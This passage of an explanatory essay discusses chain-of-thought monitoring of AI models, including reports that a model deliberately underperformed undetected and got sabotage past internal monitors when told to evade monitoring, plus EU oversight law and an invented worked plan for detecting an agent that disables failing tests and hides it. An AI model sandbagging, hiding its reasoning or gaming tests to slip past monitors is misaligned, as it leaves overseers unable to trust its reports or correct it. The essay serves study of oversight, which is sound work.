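Korbak and colleagues listed several ways to lose this advantage. Further training on results alone might make traces drift away from readable language. Developers might reward traces for looking good, or adopt designs that reason without text. The researchers also warned that harmless-looking traces could give a false sense of safety, because a model might do its harmful reasoning elsewhere. Developers would still have to show, among other things, what a model can't do without a trace before trace monitoring could support a strong argument that a system is safe, according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025).

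Later events suggest that "fragile" was the right word. In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said one reason for optimism was that models struggled to suppress information in their traces even when instructed to. Korbak, Carroll and Baker later reported for OpenAI, around the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, that models' control over their traces was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time.

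OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

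Korbak, by then at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" and wrote that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder problems than its predecessor without showing its reasoning.

OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That drop is hard to interpret by itself, because if the flags depend on the trace, a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 40% would produce the same result with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's tests of destructive actions in browsers and workplace software are more reassuring, because an action such as deleting data is visible whatever the trace contains.

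*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a monitor can miss what influenced a model even on tasks where the model needs its reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, but the finding weakens the hope that monitoring will be reliable on hard tasks. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models with at most 31 billion parameters. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to write more informative traces, although nobody knows how well the gains would survive further training or attempts at evasion.

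New designs don't always reduce visibility as much as they first seem to. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time. They measured the longest chain of computation that could occur without passing through anything people can read. This chain is 28.6 times as long as in a comparable ordinary model if the information passed between revisions counts as unreadable. The researchers could reduce that information to a few likely tokens at each position without hurting performance, and if those tokens count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. Monitors also did about equally well on the two models. Engels and colleagues caution that this depends on details of the design and training, so future models could be much less transparent.

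### What European law expects of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

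The EU has postponed these rules. For the high-risk uses the act lists, such as hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The most direct criticism of laws like this is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

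Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it anticipates part of this criticism by naming automation bias, though awareness of the bias may not help much. In the experiment by Mukhtar and colleagues, explaining a tool's limits in a manual seemed to make little difference, while warnings on the screen did. A better reply is that overseers do more than search for errors. A rejected job applicant may complain, and someone with the authority to reverse the decision can then correct an error that no inspector noticed. Another reply, from the legal scholar Johann Laux, is that the law can build in distrust of the overseers themselves, for example by having several people decide and making them accountable to others.

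These replies support keeping people involved, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands. Article 14 sets no detection rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. A provider could partly meet Green's demand by planting realistic errors and reporting how many the overseers caught.

Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples can help an outsider judge whether a test was sensible, but they are a poor way to search for faults. If one output in 20 were faulty, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including a faulty one.

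### Questions for a plan

Before relying on human inspection, an organisation should be able to answer these questions:

- **Which fault is the plan meant to catch?** Nobody can plant or count "unsafe behaviour", but they can plant cases in which an agent switches off a failing test and hides it.
- **What share of realistic planted cases does it catch?** The test should cover the whole process and the current version of the model, and include cases where the trace reveals nothing.
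- **How many sound cases does it flag?** Someone needs time to examine them all.
- **How much does each person or program read?** OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it wasn't running at the time.
- **How independent are the layers?** Two monitors built on the same model may miss the same cases, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't find anything the monitor missed.
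- **What happens after a find?** The plan should name someone who can stop the system, and make clear whether they would learn of the fault before it did any harm.

If the plan relies on traces, Davies and Bearman (2026) suggest further checks in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model must need its trace for complex reasoning, and the trace must be readable and faithful. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must do better with the trace than with the model's actions alone. Without that last comparison, a developer might credit the trace with revealing behaviour that the actions would have revealed anyway. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of this information. OpenAI disclosed Astra's weaker traces and released the model anyway, so disclosure may not be enough to stop traces from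 weakening.

### An invented plan with numbers

The following plan and its figures are invented. A company runs an AI agent on 100,000 software tasks a month and wants to know if the agent ever switches off a failing test and hides this. A monitoring program reads every trace and record of the agent's actions, and people review the tasks it flags. To measure how well this process works, colleagues secretly add 200 realistic cases to the ordinary work.

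| Planted cases | Flagged by the monitor | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in which the trace mentions the trick | 98 | 95 |
| 100 in which the trace does not mention it | 40 | 25 |
| All 200 | 138 | 120 |

The monitor flags 69% of the planted cases, and reviewers confirm 87% of those they see, so the whole process catches 60%. Reviewers see only what the monitor flags, so they can lower the detection rate but not raise it. Describing the two as independent searches, either of which could raise the alarm, would wrongly imply a detection rate of 96%.

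Even the 60% figure means little by itself, because it depends on the even split between the two kinds of case. If the trace revealed nothing in 90% of real cases, the process would catch about 32% of cases overall.

The monitor also flags 1% of sound tasks, or about 1,000 a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. Reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of these, which produces about 50 false accusations a month. If the agent hides two failing tests a month, nearly all the confirmed reports will be false. Someone can quickly check each report by switching the test back on and running it.

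Suppose those two cases a month never show in the trace. If the process has a 25% chance of catching each one, it has a 44% chance of catching at least one in a month and a 97% chance in six months. The company can claim that it would probably discover such a habit within half a year. This assumes that the chance of catching each case is independent of the others. If the process always catches some kinds of hidden case and never catches others, the agent could continue the kinds it never catches indefinitely.

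If six months passed without a real find, the company could be 95% confident that there had been no more than about 12 hidden cases among 600,000 tasks, but it couldn't conclude that there had been none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

The plan can't support a claim that the company would stop a single act of serious sabotage. The planted cases did not include sabotage, and even if the results carried over, the process would miss three in four hidden attempts. The reviewers also read the records after the agent has finished, when the damage may already be done. To make that claim, the company would need to limit what the agent can do or hold its most dangerous actions until someone has checked them.

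The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. If a new version's traces no longer contained mentions of such tricks, the detection rate on the same 200 cases could fall from 60% to 25%, even though the monitor and the reviewers were working as before.
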